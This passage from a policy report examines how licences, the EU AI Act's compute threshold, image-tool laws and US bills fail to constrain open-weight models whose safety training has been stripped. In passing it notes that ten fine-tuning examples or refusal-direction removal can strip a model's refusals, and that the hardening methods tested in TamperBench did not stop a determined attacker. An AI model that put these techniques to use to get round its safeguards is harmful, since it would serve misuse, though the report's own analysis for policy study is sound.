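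Even fewer restrictions survive when developers build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of the links between a model and an application. They kept AI-specific licences, such as Llama's or OpenRAIL, in only 0.4% of cases. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) put that figure at 4.2%. It covered only models with named training data and only chains in which every item had a known licence, so the rise is not evidence of better behaviour.

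The later study included StarCoder, a code-writing model whose licence forbids certain uses. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 did not carry StarCoder's type of licence.

Not all of these cases are breaches, and the studies compared licence labels without analysing each case legally. Many applications contain only code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when run, so their developers may release that code under MIT while the model keeps its own terms. But a user who reads only the application's licence will not learn that the model's developer forbade surveillance.

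### Commercial sites in breach

Lin and colleagues checked the licences of the 98 uncensored models behind the 52 commercial websites they studied. They found that 25 of the models barred commercial use, and that 25 of the sites used at least one of those models. By this count, nearly half the sites were breaching a licence.

The number of clear breaches may be smaller. Fifteen of the 52 sites were free, so as few as 10 of the 25 may have charged their users. A free site can still be commercial if it earns money from advertising, but Lin and colleagues do not say which of the 25 earned money that way.

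The number of breaches could also be larger, because Lin and colleagues counted only breaches of bans on commercial use. They classed Llama and Gemma terms as a "limited restriction" because most businesses may use the models. Nineteen sites used uncensored models with terms in this group. The researchers did not check whether these sites broke the models' use policies. A site that offers sexual role-play on an older Gemma model would break that model's policy.

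The person entitled to complain may be the maker of a fine-tune or merge rather than the original developer. Lin and colleagues went by each model's own licence, and the maker may have added the ban on commercial use. A hobbyist who removed a model's refusals could then have a claim against a website that earns money from the result, but would have little reason to pay a lawyer.

### No known enforcement against stripped models

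No developer seems to have publicly enforced its licence against someone who made or shared a safety-stripped model. The licensing studies describe many probable breaches but no resulting lawsuit, licence termination or takedown request. Developers may have sent private warnings, and a hub may have removed a model at a developer's request without announcing it. Hugging Face removed a stripped GLM-5.3 in October, but no report links the removal to a complaint from Zhipu AI.

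Developers have used copyright law to control their weights in disputes over unauthorised copying rather than safety training. After the LLaMA leak in 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project that helped people download the model, and GitHub removed the project. Developers can send the same kind of notice about a model that has had its safety training removed and breaches its licence, and a notice costs far less than a lawsuit.

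Copyright owners have been more active against the use of their work as training data. In 2023, a Danish rights group forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and Jewitt and colleagues report that the settlement won approval in July 2026. These owners had a financial interest and a defendant that could pay. When someone removes a model's refusals, the developer usually loses no sales, and the person who did it may be an anonymous hobbyist in another country. Suing would also risk a ruling that copyright does not protect weights at all.

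Companies that offered hosted models were among the first to promote use policies. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that in 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly recommended that organisations publish rules against harms such as spam and fraud. Use policies work better for hosted models because companies can enforce them on their own servers, whereas nobody can monitor open-weight models centrally, as Casper and colleagues point out. A licence may still deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but is unlikely to deter someone already planning a crime.

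### The European compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. People who fine-tune a model could in principle become providers too. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original model.

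A common estimate of the computing needed for training is six operations per weight for each token:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, on somewhat more than 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold for someone who modifies it is about 2.5 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

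To reach the threshold, a modifier would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens, roughly 500,000 times more than a ten-million-token fine-tune. Even ten million tokens is far more than anyone needs to remove refusals, since Qi and colleagues removed most refusals with ten examples, and refusal-direction removal involves no training.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. The example above would still fall short by a factor of about 70,000.

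The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were likely to reach the threshold at first. A high threshold makes sense because most people who fine-tune a model want it to handle a new language or a company's documents, and a low one would burden them with paperwork. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much safety a modification removes. A company that spends millions of dollars teaching a model medicine might reach the threshold without weakening the model's refusals, while someone who removes a model's safety training in an afternoon will fall far short of it.

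A lower threshold would not solve this problem by itself. The ordinary duties concern documentation and copyright, so someone who modifies a model could meet them all and still publish a version that refuses no requests.

Duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply only to the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties fall mainly on the original developers. An accompanying voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, calls for safeguards that are robust against attacks, including fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Current methods cannot make an open-weight model's safeguards that robust, since none of the hardening methods in *TamperBench* stopped a determined attacker.

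The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. There is no sign that it has treated anyone as a provider for removing a model's refusals, and it could hardly do so under its own threshold for who counts as a provider.

### Laws on image tools

Lawmakers have gone further on image models, where they can define the harm more precisely. An amendment to the EU's AI Act prohibits nudification apps and tools for making child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

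The ban applies most clearly to finished apps, because the Act's prohibitions concern AI systems that someone puts on the market or uses. It is less clear how the ban will apply to someone who uploads only an adapter, which does nothing until a user adds it to a model. The image editors that AI Forensics found on Hugging Face look more like AI systems, since visitors could run them in a browser. The ban is only days old and has no enforcement record.

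The United Kingdom chose to target the altered model itself. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The word "adapt" covers someone who fine-tunes an ordinary image model for this purpose. Police would not have to show that the person had made any images.

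The offence depends on what the model is for, so the developer of a general image model does not commit it just because somebody could misuse it. A similar law for language models with the same limit would be hard to use, because the maker of a model that refuses nothing can point to legitimate purposes.

Older laws on the images themselves already apply to users. In October 2024 a court in Bolton, England, jailed a man for 18 years for offences that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

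This duty on platforms covers images but not the adapters that make them. The EU's Digital Services Act is wider, requiring hosting services to let people report any illegal content and to act on the reports. A hub would have to deal with a report about an illegal adapter. But no EU law makes a language model illegal simply because it no longer refuses requests, so reporting one would not oblige the hub to remove it.

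### Proposals in the United States

In late April 2026, the research consortium NCITE demonstrated several stripped models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that it was frightening how easily people could get such software on "kind of the black market". WYSU points out that the models and the tools for making them are on Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. Congress can regulate an American company that hosts models openly much more easily than an illegal trade.

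Three later proposals do not focus on hubs or people who modify models, and there is no evidence that the demonstration prompted them. In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development.

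In July Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, sponsored a bipartisan bill that would require AI companies to have a "kill switch". According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. A company could shut down a model it hosts, but not copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

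A draft Senate bill from September could matter more. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government would have to block an open-weight model before its release. This would help with models stripped of their safety training only if officials also tested each model with its refusals removed, as Dombrowski and colleagues did to measure the safety gap.

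A US law would also have limited reach abroad. About half of new stripped models are built from Chinese models, which their developers can publish on Chinese hubs regardless of US law. Sokhansanj adds that individuals and small teams make most stripped models, so regulators have few companies to pressure. None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.
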